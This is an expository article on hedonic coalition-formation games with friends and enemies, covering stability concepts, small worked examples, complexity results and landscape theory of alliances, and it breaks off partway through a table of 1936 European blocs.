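# Coalition formation with friends and enemies: how agents who like some and dislike others divide into stable teams

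## The model: agents, teams and what makes a partition stable

A hedonic game models how agents, such as people, firms or countries, divide into teams when each cares only about who its own teammates are. For example, suppose students pick their own study groups. Ada wants to work with Ben and would rather not work with Carl, but if Carl is in another group, she does not care who else is in it. Once the groups exist, some students may want to change them. Carl may try to join Ada and Ben, or three friends in different groups may leave to form a new one together. Game theorists call a division into teams stable if no such change would occur, and they have several definitions of stability that differ in which changes agents can make. For each definition, they ask whether a stable division exists and how much work it takes to find one or to check whether a proposed division is stable.

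### Where the model came from

The idea began in economics. In *Hedonic Coalitions*, Greenberg and Dreze (1980; later cited as Drèze and Greenberg) studied people who carry out economic activities in groups and have preferences about which group they belong to. Each person's utility depended on the goods they consumed and the coalition they were in. A coalition, or team, is any non-empty set of agents. Greenberg and Dreze found that, except under quite restrictive assumptions, goods may have to pass from one coalition to another before the economy reaches Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. They also asked when no individual has both the incentive and the opportunity to change coalition, and introduced two concepts of "individual stability" to describe this.

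Some twenty years later, Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001) and Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, removed goods from the model and kept only each agent's ranking of the teams it might belong to. This is what "hedonic game" means today. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez studied deviations by groups. One of their sufficient conditions for stability is that every set of agents, however small, contains a team whose members all like it at least as much as any other team they could form within that set. If this holds, a stable partition can be built by forming such a team, setting its members aside, and repeating with whoever remains. Nobody in the first team can do better, so nobody in it will join a breakaway, and the same reasoning applies to each later team in turn. They also showed that several natural-looking restrictions on preferences do not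 guarantee stability.

Bogomolnaia and Jackson studied deviations by one agent at a time. Suksompong (2018), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, credits them with the single-player notions of stability that the field now uses. They also introduced additively separable games, which include games of friends and enemies. In these games, the value an agent assigns to a team is the sum of the values it assigns to the members.

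### Values, utilities and the graph of relations

A hedonic game consists of a finite set of n agents and, for each agent, a ranking, possibly with ties, of all the teams that contain it. An outcome is a partition, often called a coalition structure, which divides the agents into teams so that each agent is in exactly one. An agent's preference between two partitions depends only on its own team in each.

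Written out in full, such a game is enormous. Each agent belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible teams, so with twenty agents everyone would have to rank 524,288 of them. An additively separable game needs far less. Agent i gives each other agent j a number v_i(j), positive if i likes having j around and negative if not, and its utility from a team S is

u_i(S) = the sum of v_i(j) over all members j of S other than i.

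Being alone is worth 0. With twenty agents each of them now states nineteen numbers.

Additive utilities are compact, but they cannot represent an agent who likes either of two others but not both at once, or one who minds that two of its friends dislike each other. Suksompong shows that letting agents assign values to whole subsets of teammates, as well as to single ones, restores full generality, but the description can then become as long as the full ranking.

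One can draw an additively separable game as a directed graph in which each agent is a point and an arrow from i to j carries the number v_i(j). If agents only distinguish friends from enemies, the sign of the number is enough. In the lecture notes *Hedonic Games*, Varricchio draws a solid arrow from i to j if i considers j a friend and a dashed one if i considers j an enemy. The direction matters because i may consider j a friend while j considers i an enemy. If v_i(j) = v_j(i) for every pair, the game is symmetric, and a single undirected line with one number can replace each pair of arrows.

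### Three ways to weigh friends against enemies

Which team an agent prefers depends on how it weighs friends against enemies, since a larger team may contain more of both. Three rules for this weighing dominate the literature, and Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2022) study all three together in *Single-Agent Dynamics in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*.

Under equal-weight preferences, a friend is worth +1 and an enemy −1, so an agent's utility is the number of friends in its team minus the number of enemies. In 2006, Dimitrov, Borm, Hendrickx and Sung proposed two rules that give one of these counts strict priority over the other. Under friends-first preferences ("appreciation of friends"), an agent wants as many friends as possible and breaks ties by having fewer enemies. With n agents, valuing a friend at n and an enemy at −1 produces this order, because an agent can have at most n −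 1 enemies and one additional friend outweighs them all. Under enemies-first preferences ("aversion to enemies"), an agent wants as few enemies as possible and breaks ties by having more friends. A friend is then worth 1 and an enemy −n.

In a game with nine agents, one agent might have four friends and four enemies, and a choice between three teams.

| The agent's teammates | Equal weight (+1, −1) | Friends first (9, −1) | Enemies first (1, −9) |
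|---|---|---|---|
| all four friends, all four enemies | 0 | 32 | −32 |
| three friends, one enemy | 2 | 26 | −6 |
| one friend | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The agent chooses the team with everybody when friends take priority, the team with only the single friend when enemies take priority, and the team in the middle row when the weights are equal. The large numbers only encode an order of priority, so replacing 9 by 18 throughout would not change how any agent ranks the teams.

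### What counts as stable

The definitions of stability differ in who may move and whose permission they need. *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2005) compares them. All of them are myopic, meaning that an agent considers only the immediate result of a move, not how others will respond. "Better" always means strictly better.

- A partition is individually rational if no agent would rather be alone.
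- It is Nash stable if no agent would rather move, on its own, to another existing team or to a new team of its own.
- It is individually stable if no agent can make such a move to its own benefit without harming a member of the team it joins.
- It is contractually individually stable if no agent can make such a move to its own benefit without harming either a member of the team it joins or a member of the team it leaves.
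- It is core stable if no set of agents could form a new team that each of them strictly prefers to its present one. A set that could do so blocks the partition.
- It is strictly core stable if no set of agents could form a new team that is better for at least one of them and worse for none. A set that could do so weakly blocks the partition.

Some of these stability conditions imply others. Nash stability is the strictest condition on single-agent moves because the mover needs nobody's consent, so every Nash-stable partition is also individually stable. Individual stability implies contractual individual stability, which gives more agents a veto. Every strictly core-stable partition is core stable, because a team that all its members strictly prefer is also better for at least one member and worse for none. Strict core stability also implies individual stability, because if an agent could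 benefit from joining a team without harming anyone there, the enlarged team would weakly block the partition.

Nash, individual and core stability each imply individual rationality. An agent who would rather be alone can leave for an empty team, where nobody can object, so the partition is neither Nash stable nor individually stable. That agent is also a blocking set by itself, so the partition is not core stable. Contractual individual stability does not imply individual rationality, because the teammates left behind may object. Nash stability and core stability do not imply each other.

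Sung and Dimitrov give a three-player example of a partition that is core stable but not Nash stable. Simple numbers can reproduce the players' rankings. Call the players P, Q and R. P gives Q the value 1 and R the value −2, while Q and R each give both of the others the value 1. The partition {P,Q}, {R} is not Nash stable, because R would raise its utility from 0 to 2 by joining the pair. But no set of agents blocks it. P already has its best possible team, so only Q and R could block, and Q would get the same from R as it gets from P. The example also has no strictly core-stable partition. The pair {Q,R} weakly blocks {P,Q}, {R}, since R gains and Q loses nothing. Similarly, {P,Q} weakly blocks {P}, {Q,R}, since P gains and Q loses nothing. Every other partition fails to be even core stable.

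Conversely, a partition can be Nash stable but blocked by a group. Take three couples, A₁ with B₁, A₂ with B₂ and A₃ with B₃, under equal weights. Partners are mutual friends, the three A's are mutual friends of one another, and all other pairs are mutual enemies. If each couple is a team, everyone has utility 1. A₁ would get 0 by joining A₂ and B₂, one a friend and the other an enemy, and nobody else has a better move either, so the partition is Nash stable. Yet the three A's block it, because {A₁,A₂,A₃} would give each of them two friends and no enemies. None of them can form this team by moving alone, because the friends they want are still in teams with their partners. A single agent who joins a team must accept its existing members, whereas a group that breaks away chooses its own members but needs every one of them to want the move.

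### The two-agent chase

The smallest game without a Nash-stable partition has two agents. B wants to be with A, but A wants to be alone, so v_B(A) = 1 and v_A(B) = −1. There are only two partitions, and neither is stable. If the agents are apart, B joins A, and if they are together, A leaves, so the two moves alternate forever. The weighting makes no difference because each agent has only one other agent to value, and only the sign of that value matters.

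Under the other definitions, a stable partition exists. Keeping A and B apart is individually stable, because B's move would harm A. It is also core stable and strictly core stable, because the only new team that could form is {A,B}, and A would be worse off in it. Nash stability fails here because agents may join a team against its members' wishes. This is realistic in some cases, since residents can't easily keep a neighbour from moving into their street, but a club or an alliance usually decides whom it admits.

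Contractual individual stability is weak enough to accept even the partition in which the two are together. A would like to leave, but that would lower B's utility from 1 to 0, so B can refuse to let it go. This need for consent is also why every hedonic game has a contractually individually stable partition. If we start from any partition and carry out permitted moves one at a time, each move makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, so no partition can recur. Since there are finitely many partitions, the process must stop at a stable one. Sung and Dimitrov use an argument of this type to prove that a stable partition always exists even under a somewhat stronger notion, which lets whole groups move but still requires the consent of those they leave.

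The core comes with no such guarantee. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) gives an example with three agents, each of whom likes both of the others but would rather be alone than in a team of three. Agent a prefers b to c as a partner, b prefers c to a, and c prefers a to b. The team of three is unstable because each member would rather leave, and if all three are alone, any two will pair up. Once two are together, the third can always form a new pair with one of them: c takes b from a, then a takes c from b, then b takes a from c. These preferences are not additively separable, because under addition an agent that likes each of two others would like having both even more. Additively separable games can also have an empty core, and the standard example is a ring of five agents.

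### Three people in a chain

A game slightly larger than the chase shows how close the definitions are. A and B are mutual friends, B and C are mutual friends, and A and C are mutual enemies. B could be a person whose two friends do not get along.

Under equal weights, the utilities in the two partitions of most interest are these.

| Partition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A,B,C} | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
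| {A,B}, {C} | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The partition {A,B,C} is Nash stable, but only just. An agent can leave only to form a team of its own, worth 0. A and C already have 0, and B would lose 2. Core stability depends on whether a set of agents could gain by leaving together. A would prefer to be alone with B, but B would fall from 2 to 1, and the same is true of C and B. A and C together would each get −1. Since B loses in every smaller team, and A and C cannot gain without B, no set blocks the partition even weakly. The partition is therefore strictly core stable and passes all six tests.

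In the partition {A,B}, {C}, C would not gain by joining the pair, because a friend and an enemy together are worth no more to C than being alone. B could leave A for C but would get 1 either way, and A already has the best team it can have. No agent gains by moving, so the partition is Nash stable. It is also core stable, because every member of a blocking set must gain, and B would not gain from a team with C, although C would. The partition is not in the strict core, because {B,C} is better for C and no worse for B, and so weakly blocks it.

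The partition {A}, {B,C} has the same properties by symmetry. The two remaining partitions are unstable. If all three agents are alone, A and B want to form a team, and if A and C are together without B, both would rather be alone. The chain therefore has three partitions that are both Nash stable and core stable, so stability alone does not determine which one forms. All three give the group a total utility of 2 but distribute it very differently. B prefers the team of three, while A and C each prefer to be alone with B. These results also depend on exact ties. If A and C disliked each other slightly more than they liked B, each of them would leave {A,B,C}.

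### The vocabulary of computational difficulty

Three agents have only five possible partitions, few enough to check by hand, but twenty agents have about 52 trillion. Research on hedonic games has therefore been as much about computing stable partitions as about whether they exist. The results use the terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input.

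An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists consider such algorithms efficient. Checking whether a partition is Nash stable takes polynomial time, since it only requires comparing each agent's team with at most n other teams.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether an additively separable game has a Nash-stable partition is such a question, because the partition itself serves as the proof. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Computer scientists generally believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. *Computational Complexity in Additive Hedonic Games* (Sung and Dimitrov,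 2008) explains that one usually proves a problem hard by a reduction, which efficiently translates every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new problem with the same answer.

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof. Checking whether a partition is core stable is in coNP because a single blocking team proves a "no", whereas proving a "yes" seems to require ruling out all 2ⁿ − 1 possible teams. The hardest problems in coNP are called coNP-complete. Woeginger instead asks whether a blocking team exists, and so classifies the same problem under NP.

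The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, contains questions of the form "is there an X such that for all Y some easily checked condition holds?" Whether a core-stable partition exists is such a question, where X is a partition, Y is a team, and the condition is that Y does not block X. Even when a partition is given, checking that no team blocks it can be coNP-complete. Problems complete for this level are at least as hard as everything in NP and coNP, and most researchers believe they are harder.

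PLS-completeness applies to search problems that always have a solution because each improving step raises some score and the steps must eventually run out. The number of steps can still be exponential, and PLS-complete problems are the hardest of this type. Finding a Nash-stable partition in a symmetric additively separable game is PLS-complete, as Brandt and colleagues note, citing a proof by Gairing and Savani. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the fast-growing part of the running time depends only on some parameter k and not on the size of the whole input. For 1,000 agents and k = 10, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n² steps needs about a billion, which is easy for a computer, while 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps are out of reach for any computer. For games with friends and enemies, Chen, Csáji and colleagues (2023), in *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals*, use parameters such as the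 size of the largest team and the number of relations that any one agent has.

### How hard stability is in general

For additively separable games with arbitrary values the picture is as follows.

| Kind of stability | Checking a given partition | Deciding whether a stable one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual individual | polynomial time | always exists |
| Individual | polynomial time | NP-complete |
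| Nash | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Core | coNP-complete | complete for the second level |
| Strict core | coNP-complete | complete for the second level |

Researchers took about a decade to fill in the right-hand column. Ballester began the work in 2004 with games in which each agent lists, in order, all the teams it finds at least as good as being alone. Checking whether a partition is core stable is then easy, because the lists contain every team that could block it, but deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is NP-complete. The proof Woeginger gives shows how to build hard games from small unstable ones. It starts from exact cover by 3-sets, the NP-complete problem of deciding, given some elements and a collection of triples of them, whether one can choose triples that contain each element exactly once. With the elements a to f and the triples abc, cde and def, the answer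 is yes, because abc and def together contain each element once.

For each element x, the proof creates three agents, x, x′ and x″. On their own, they are in the three-player situation described above, where any pair breaks up because the third agent can make one member a better offer. But x most prefers a team made up of the elements of one of its triples. Once x joins such a team, x′ and x″ can pair up, and no one remains to draw either of them away. A core-stable partition therefore exists if and only if every element can be placed in such a team, which is the same as solving the puzzle. A fast method for deciding whether a stable partition exists would thus also decide quickly whether the puzzle has a solution.

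With additive utilities, n² numbers describe the whole game, but deciding whether a stable partition exists is still hard. Sung and Dimitrov showed in 2008 that the problem is NP-hard for core and strict core stability, even if all the numbers stay below a fixed bound, and NP-complete for Nash and individual stability. Their proof for the core uses the same puzzle. The three-player trap is not available in additive games, so they attach an unstable five-agent game to each element and let one of the five agents leave for a "committee" that stands for a triple.

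Whether the core problem was in NP remained open until Woeginger proved in 2013 that it is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games*, Peters (2015) extended this result to the strict core, which Woeginger's survey had listed as an open problem. He also showed that the hardness persists when values are symmetric, and when each agent has a non-zero value for at most ten others.

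The gap between the rows of the table matters in practice. General-purpose solvers now handle many large NP-complete problems, so Peters expects that they can find Nash-stable partitions, or show that none exist, in many practical cases. For the core, he expects that the same solvers would have to run exponentially many times.

Peters and Elkind (2015), in *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games*, trace much of the difficulty of these problems to two features that many kinds of hedonic game share. If agents can rank teams of two in any way they wish and are sufficiently averse to enemies, then deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is NP-hard. This holds largely regardless of whether agents add up their values, average them, or judge a team in some other way.

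In games with only friends and enemies, an agent gives every friend the same value, so it cannot prefer one friend to another as a partner. The cycles of rival offers used in these proofs depend on such preferences. A core-stable partition always exists under both friends-first and enemies-first preferences. However, Brandt and colleagues prove that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists remains NP-complete even if every value is +1 or −1.

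## Mutual relations: when win-win and loss-loss ties guarantee stability

The two-agent chase has no Nash-stable partition because B wants to be with A and A does not want to be with B. If both agents in every pair gain or lose the same amount from being teammates, no such chase can go on forever, however many agents there are. Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved in 2002 that every additively separable game with such symmetric values has a Nash-stable partition. When agents only distinguish friends from enemies and all weigh them by the same rule, values are symmetric if all relations are mutual. Under equal weights, for example, a win-win relation is worth +1 to both agents and a loss-loss relation −1 to both.

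### Why selfish moves must end

The proof tracks P, the sum of v_i(j) over all pairs of teammates in a partition, counting each pair once. Since v_i(j) = v_j(i), either teammate's value gives the same sum.

Suppose agent i leaves its team S for another team T, which may be empty. This only affects pairs that include i. P loses v_i(j) for each agent j that i leaves behind and gains v_i(j) for each agent j that it joins, so

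change in P = (sum of v_i(j) over all j in T) − (sum of v_i(j) over all j in S other than i).

The first sum is i's new utility and the second is its old utility, so P changes by exactly i's own gain. For example, if an agent under equal weights leaves a team with two of its friends and three of its enemies to join a single friend, its utility rises from −1 to 1. P loses 2 for the two friendly pairs that split up, gains 3 for the three hostile pairs that split up, and gains 1 for the new friendly pair, so it also rises by 2.

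Agents move only if they gain, so every move raises P and no partition can occur twice. There are finitely many partitions, so the moves must end, and they can only end at a partition where no agent gains by moving, which is Nash stable. This holds for any starting partition and any order of moves. Game theorists call a quantity like P a potential function. It also follows that any partition with the highest possible P is Nash stable.

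The agents do not need to know or care about P for this to work. The total utility of all agents is 2P, since each pair counts once for each member. When an agent moves, its old teammates together lose what it gives up by leaving them, and its new teammates together gain what it gains by joining them. The other agents' combined gain therefore equals the mover's, though some of them may be worse off.

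Bullinger notes in *Boundaries to Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that the argument extends to what Suksompong calls subset-neutral games. In these games, sets of more than two agents can also have values, and every member of a set receives the set's value when all of them are on the same team. For example, three people might benefit from one another only when all three are together. For these games, P is the sum of the values of all sets whose members are on the same team.

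### How many moves it takes

Under equal weights, P is an integer between −n(n − 1)/2 and n(n − 1)/2, because there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of agents. Each move raises P by at least 1, so there can be at most n(n − 1) moves.

We can halve this bound. Let f be the number of pairs of friends and e the number of pairs of enemies. P is at most f, when all friends and no enemies are together, and at least −e. The number of moves is therefore at most f + e, which is the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. If everyone starts alone, P starts at 0, so there can be at most f moves.

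The same counting argument works for the other two rules. Under friends-first preferences, each pair of friends adds n to P and each pair of enemies subtracts 1, so P lies between −e and nf. Under enemies-first preferences, P lies between −ne and f. Either way, the range is at most n times the number of pairs, which is n²(n − 1)/2.

| Rule | Most moves possible | With 10 agents | With 100 agents |
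|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 4,950 |
| Friends first | n²(n − 1)/2 | 450 | 495,000 |
| Enemies first | n²(n − 1)/2 | 450 | 495,000 |

These are upper limits, and the actual number of moves may be much lower. Under enemies-first preferences, for example, agents who start alone need at most f moves, just as under equal weights. All the bounds are polynomial in n, so when friends and enemies are mutual, a computer can quickly find a Nash-stable partition by letting agents move until none wants to. Without mutual relations, even deciding whether such a partition exists is NP-complete.

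### When values can be of any size

With arbitrary symmetric values, the moves still end, but they may take very long. If the values are integers, the range of P is the sum of their absolute values. A number with fifty binary digits can be about a quadrillion, so even a game with a short description can allow an enormous number of small improvements. Brandt and colleagues show that some symmetric games take exponentially many moves to reach a Nash-stable partition. The same is true for individual stability, where an agent can join a team only if no member objects.

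Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, prove that finding a Nash-stable partition in a symmetric game is PLS-complete. This is strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists, even one that doesn't follow the moves one by one. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in PLS, including several for which researchers have sought one for decades.

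Their proof starts from party affiliation games, in which each player must join one of two parties and wants the highest total value from its fellow members. Finding a stable division was already known to be PLS-complete, even if all values are negative. A hedonic game with only negative values is trivial to solve because every agent can be alone, so Gairing and Savani had to force the agents into exactly two teams.

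They do this by adding two agents, which we call anchors. Each ordinary agent and each anchor value each other at W, which is larger than the sum of the absolute values of all the original relations. The anchors value each other at −M, where M is larger than W times the number of ordinary agents. An anchor would therefore rather be alone than share a team with the other anchor, whoever else is in it. An ordinary agent always wants to be with an anchor, because no difference in its other teammates could make up for losing W. Every Nash-stable partition thus consists of two teams, each containing one anchor. Since the ordinary agents value both anchors equally, they choose between the two teams exactly as they would between two parties.

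Finding a stable partition is still PLS-complete when the new team can refuse a newcomer (individual stability), although Gairing and Savani needed a much longer proof to show this. If at most two teams may form, an individually stable partition can be found in polynomial time, so the trick with two anchors does not work here.

The problem becomes easy if the old team can also refuse to let an agent leave. In a symmetric game, this is because each agent moves at most twice. An agent can only join a team in which nobody dislikes it, and since feelings are mutual, it dislikes nobody there either. Later newcomers need its consent, so its utility never falls below 0. It will therefore move again only to a team that contains a friend, and after that neither of them will let the other leave.

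Gairing and Savani find that majority votes also help if both teams vote. Suppose an agent can move only if, among the agents who are not indifferent, most of those it leaves want it to leave and most of those it joins want it to join. Every move then raises the number of friendly pairs on the same team minus the number of hostile pairs on the same team. This difference is P under equal weights, and it can rise at most n(n − 1)/2 times no matter how large the real values are. If only the new team votes, the problem is PLS-complete again.

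### Why agreement in sign is not enough

Symmetry requires more than that both agents in a relation gain or both lose. Five agents, numbered 1 to 5, stand in a ring. Each values the next agent at 2, the previous one at 1 and the other two at −10. All neighbours therefore have win-win relations, and all other pairs have loss-loss relations. Varricchio uses a ring of this kind in *Lecture 26* to show that the core can be empty, and Woeginger gives a version with −4 instead of −10. The ring has no Nash-stable or individually stable partition either.

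1. No stable partition contains a team of three or more. Among any three agents in the ring, at least two are not neighbours. Each of those two gets at most 2 + 1 − 10 = −7 and would rather be alone.
2. No stable partition contains a pair who are not neighbours, since both get −10.
3. The only remaining partitions consist of neighbouring pairs and single agents. Five is an odd number, so at least one agent is alone. We can number the agents so that it is agent 1. Agent 5 is then either alone, with utility 0, or with agent 4, with utility 1. It would get 2 from agent 1, and agent 1 would rise from 0 to 1.

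The change in the third case rules out all three kinds of stability. Agent 5 gains by joining agent 1, so the partition is not Nash stable. Agent 1 is willing to accept agent 5, so the partition is not individually stable. Since both agents gain, {5,1} blocks the partition, which is therefore not core stable.

If the agents start from {1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and keep moving, they go round in a circle.

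| Who moves | New partition |
|---|---|
| 5 leaves 4 for 1 | {5,1}, {2,3}, {4} |
| 3 leaves 2 for 4 | {5,1}, {2}, {3,4} |
| 1 leaves 5 for 2 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5} |
| 4 leaves 3 for 5 | {1,2}, {3}, {4,5} |
| 2 leaves 1 for 3 | {1}, {2,3}, {4,5} |

Five moves restore the original partition. At each step the mover gains 1, the agent it joins gains 1, and the agent it leaves loses 2, so total utility stays at 6. With symmetric values, the agent left behind would lose only what the mover gave up, which was 1, and the total would rise. If neighbours valued each other at 1.5, agent 5 would not prefer agent 1 to agent 4, and the starting partition would be stable.

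Multiplying all of one agent's values by the same positive number does not change which teams it prefers, so a game has a Nash-stable partition whenever rescaling agents' values in this way can make it symmetric. Rescaling cannot make the ring symmetric. To make the values between agents 1 and 2 equal, agent 2's multiplier must be twice agent 1's. Agent 3's must then be twice agent 2's, and so on round the ring, until agent 1's multiplier has to be 32 times itself, which is impossible for a positive number.

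The ring's closed shape matters too. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (Igarashi and Elkind, 2016) studies games in which a team can form only if links in a communication network connect its members. If the network has no cycles, some partition is both core stable and individually stable, whatever the agents' preferences. If it has a cycle, there are preferences for which no partition is individually stable. Suppose that only neighbours in the ring of five are linked, and that the link between 5 and 1 is removed. In the partition {1}, {2,3}, {4,5}, agent 5 would still like to join agent 1 but can't, and nobody else wants to move.

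A ring with an even number of agents is also stable, because they can all pair up. With four agents, the pairs {1,2} and {3,4} give agents 1 and 3 their favourite partners. Agent 2 would prefer to be with agent 3, but agent 3 would lose by switching. If agent 2 joined {3,4} instead, it would also be with agent 4, whom it values at −10.

None of this can happen if agents only sort one another into friends and enemies and all use the same one of the three rules. Each agent then gives all its friends the same value, so relations that agree in sign are symmetric.

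### Groups can still break away

Symmetry guarantees Nash stability but not core stability. *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games* (Aziz, Brandt and Seedig, 2010) gives a symmetric game with six agents and an empty core, adapted from an example by Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez. The pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 have value 6. The pairs 2–3, 4–5 and 6–1 have value 5. Agents 1, 3 and 5 value one another at 4. All other pairs have value −33.

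Each agent values its friends at no more than 19 in total, so no agent accepts a teammate it values at −33. The possible teams are therefore single agents, pairs with a positive value, {1,3,5}, and three other teams of three.

| Team | Utilities |
|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 10 for agent 1, 11 for agent 2, 9 for agent 3 |
| {3,4,5} | 10 for agent 3, 11 for agent 4, 9 for agent 5 |
| {5,6,1} | 10 for agent 5, 11 for agent 6, 9 for agent 1 |

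Any two of these teams share a member, so at most one of them can form. If none does, everybody gets at most 8, the amount {1,3,5} gives its members, and {1,2,3} blocks the partition. If {1,2,3} forms, agent 3 gets 9, agent 4 at most 5 and agent 5 at most 6. {3,4,5} would give them 10, 11 and 9, so it blocks the partition. Likewise, {5,6,1} blocks any partition with {3,4,5}, and {1,2,3} blocks any partition with {5,6,1}, so no partition is core stable.

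The potential argument does not extend to groups because the agents a group leaves behind can lose as much as the group gains. The partition {1,2,3}, {4}, {5,6} is Nash stable, and its P of 21 is the highest possible. If agents 3, 4 and 5 break away together, the partition becomes {1,2}, {3,4,5}, {6}. They gain 15 in total, but agents 1, 2 and 6 lose 15, so P stays at 21. Two similar breakaways, by {5,6,1} and then {1,2,3}, restore the original partition.

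Aziz and colleagues use this game as a building block to prove that deciding whether a symmetric game has a core-stable partition is NP-hard, a result that Peters later strengthened. They again start from exact cover by 3-sets and make a copy of the game's six agents for each element. Each triple corresponds to a team that the sixth agents from its three elements' copies can join. Each of them gets a utility of 11¼ there, just above the 11 it could get within its own copy. Once the sixth agent has left a copy, the partition {1,2}, {3,4,5} of the other five is stable. So the whole game has a core-stable partition only if some choice of triples covers every element exactly once.

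Some symmetric games are also guaranteed to have a core-stable partition. *Coalition formation games with separable preferences* (Burani and Zwicker, 2003) gives sufficient conditions for core-stable and Nash-stable partitions to exist, based on how the values can be broken down into simpler components.

With mutual friends and enemies, the core is never empty under friends-first or enemies-first preferences. The case where friends and enemies have equal weight is less well understood, but the strict core can be empty. Suppose five agents, A to E, stand in a row, where neighbours are mutual friends and all other pairs are mutual enemies. An agent at the end of a row of four has one friend and two enemies, so the only teams in which nobody would rather be alone are single agents, neighbouring pairs and rows of three. In the partition {A,B,C}, {D,E}, agent C has utility 0 and D has 1. The pair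 {C,D} would give C a utility of 1 and leave D no worse off, so it weakly blocks the partition. Every other partition is either weakly blocked in the same way, with one agent indifferent to switching, or unstable for a simpler reason.

Still, {A,B,C}, {D,E} is core stable. B and E would not gain by joining a new team, since they already have the most they could ever get. D could do better only with both C and E, which would leave C at 0. The only agents left to form a new team are A and C, who are enemies. None of the works cited here settles whether the core can be empty under symmetric equal weights. The six-agent game does not settle it either, since it relies on friends who are worth 4, 5 and 6.

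### A stable partition may be far from the best

Selfish moves end when no single agent can raise P by moving, but several agents moving together may still be able to raise it. Suppose five agents again form a ring, this time with equal weights, where neighbours are mutual friends and all other pairs are mutual enemies. If all five are in one team, each has two friends and two enemies, and so a utility of 0. Nobody gains by leaving to be alone, so the partition is Nash stable. But splitting into {1,2,3} and {4,5} would give agents 1 to 5 utilities of 0, 2, 0, 1 and 1, leaving three better off and nobody worse off.

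The gap can grow with the number of agents. In the earlier example, the A's of all the couples are friends of one another. With ten couples instead of three, the partition into couples is still Nash stable and gives everyone a utility of 1, for a total of 20. If the ten A's formed a team and left each B on its own, each A would have nine friends and the total would be 90. With k couples, the two totals are 2k and k(k − 1).

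Under equal weights, finding the partition with the highest P is a well-known problem in computer science called correlation clustering. P is then the number of friendly pairs who are together minus the number of hostile pairs who are together. Since the number e of hostile pairs is fixed, maximising P is the same as maximising P + e, which counts the friendly pairs who are together plus the hostile pairs who are apart. Correlation clustering is usually used to sort items, such as documents, into groups when all one knows is which pairs seem similar and which seem different. Bansal, Blum and Chawla introduced the problem in the early 2000s and proved that it is NP-hard.

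For mutual friends and enemies under equal weights, agents can reach a Nash-stable partition in at most n(n − 1)/2 moves, but no known algorithm finds the best partition in polynomial time. For additively separable games, Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010) show in *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that maximising the utility of the worst-off agent is also NP-hard. Even with symmetric values, they find that checking that no other partition would make an agent better off and nobody worse off than a given one is coNP-complete.

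## Gains and losses that teammates can share: alliances and payoffs on networks

In the games described so far, an agent cannot pass on what it gets from a teammate. If Ada enjoys working with Ben, she can't hand him part of her enjoyment. But two firms that save 10 million a year by sharing a warehouse can split the money 5 and 5 or 8 and 2, and whether they stay together may depend on the split. Game theorists call utility transferable if a team's members can divide their total gain however they choose.

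Transfers change which relations hold a team together. Suppose B values A's company at 3 and A values B's at −1. Without transfers, B keeps joining A and A keeps leaving. If B can pay A, a payment of 2 leaves each of them with 1, and both want to stay. With transfers, only the sum of the two values matters. We call this sum the tie w(i,j) between agents i and j. It is the pair's joint gain, or their joint loss if it is negative. The tie has the same sign for both agents, though they can disagree about how to divide it.

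### Landscape theory

In *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett put numbers on pairs of real countries and used them to predict which side each would take in a war. Countries in their model do not pay one another. Each has a size s_i and, with every other country, a propensity p_ij, which is positive if the two tend to cooperate and negative if they tend to conflict. All of them must join one of two blocs. As *Optimizing Conflicts in the Formation of Strategic Alliances* restates the model, the frustration of country i in a configuration X is

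F_i(X) = the sum of s_j p_ij d_ij(X) over all other countries j,

where d_ij(X) is 0 if i and j are in the same bloc and 1 if they are in different blocs. A country is frustrated when its friends are on the other side, and large friends count for more. The energy of the configuration adds up these frustrations, weighted by size:

E(X) = the sum of s_i F_i(X) over all countries i.

For example, if two countries of sizes 2 and 3 have a propensity of 1 and end up in different blocs, the smaller one's frustration rises by 3 and the larger one's by 2. The energy rises by 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12.

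This is a hedonic game with two teams, in which country i gives country j the value s_j p_ij. The values are not symmetric, because a large ally matters more to a small country than the small country matters to it. But multiplying each country's values by its own size gives s_i s_j p_ij, which is the same for both. The potential argument therefore applies, and the energy falls at every switch until no single country wants to change blocs. Axelrod and Bennett picture energy as height on a landscape, with the countries rolling downhill into a valley.

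"A Landscape Theory of Aggregation" tests its theory on seventeen European countries with data from 1936. It measures each country's size by an index of national capabilities, and estimates each pair's propensity to work together from ethnic conflict, religion, border disputes, forms of government and past wars. Seventeen countries can divide into two blocs in 2¹⁷/2 = 65,536 ways, and only two of these divisions were valleys in the landscape.

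| Valley | One bloc | The other bloc |
|---|---|---|
| First | Britain, France, Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Denmark, Greece, Yugoslavia | Germany, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Portugal |
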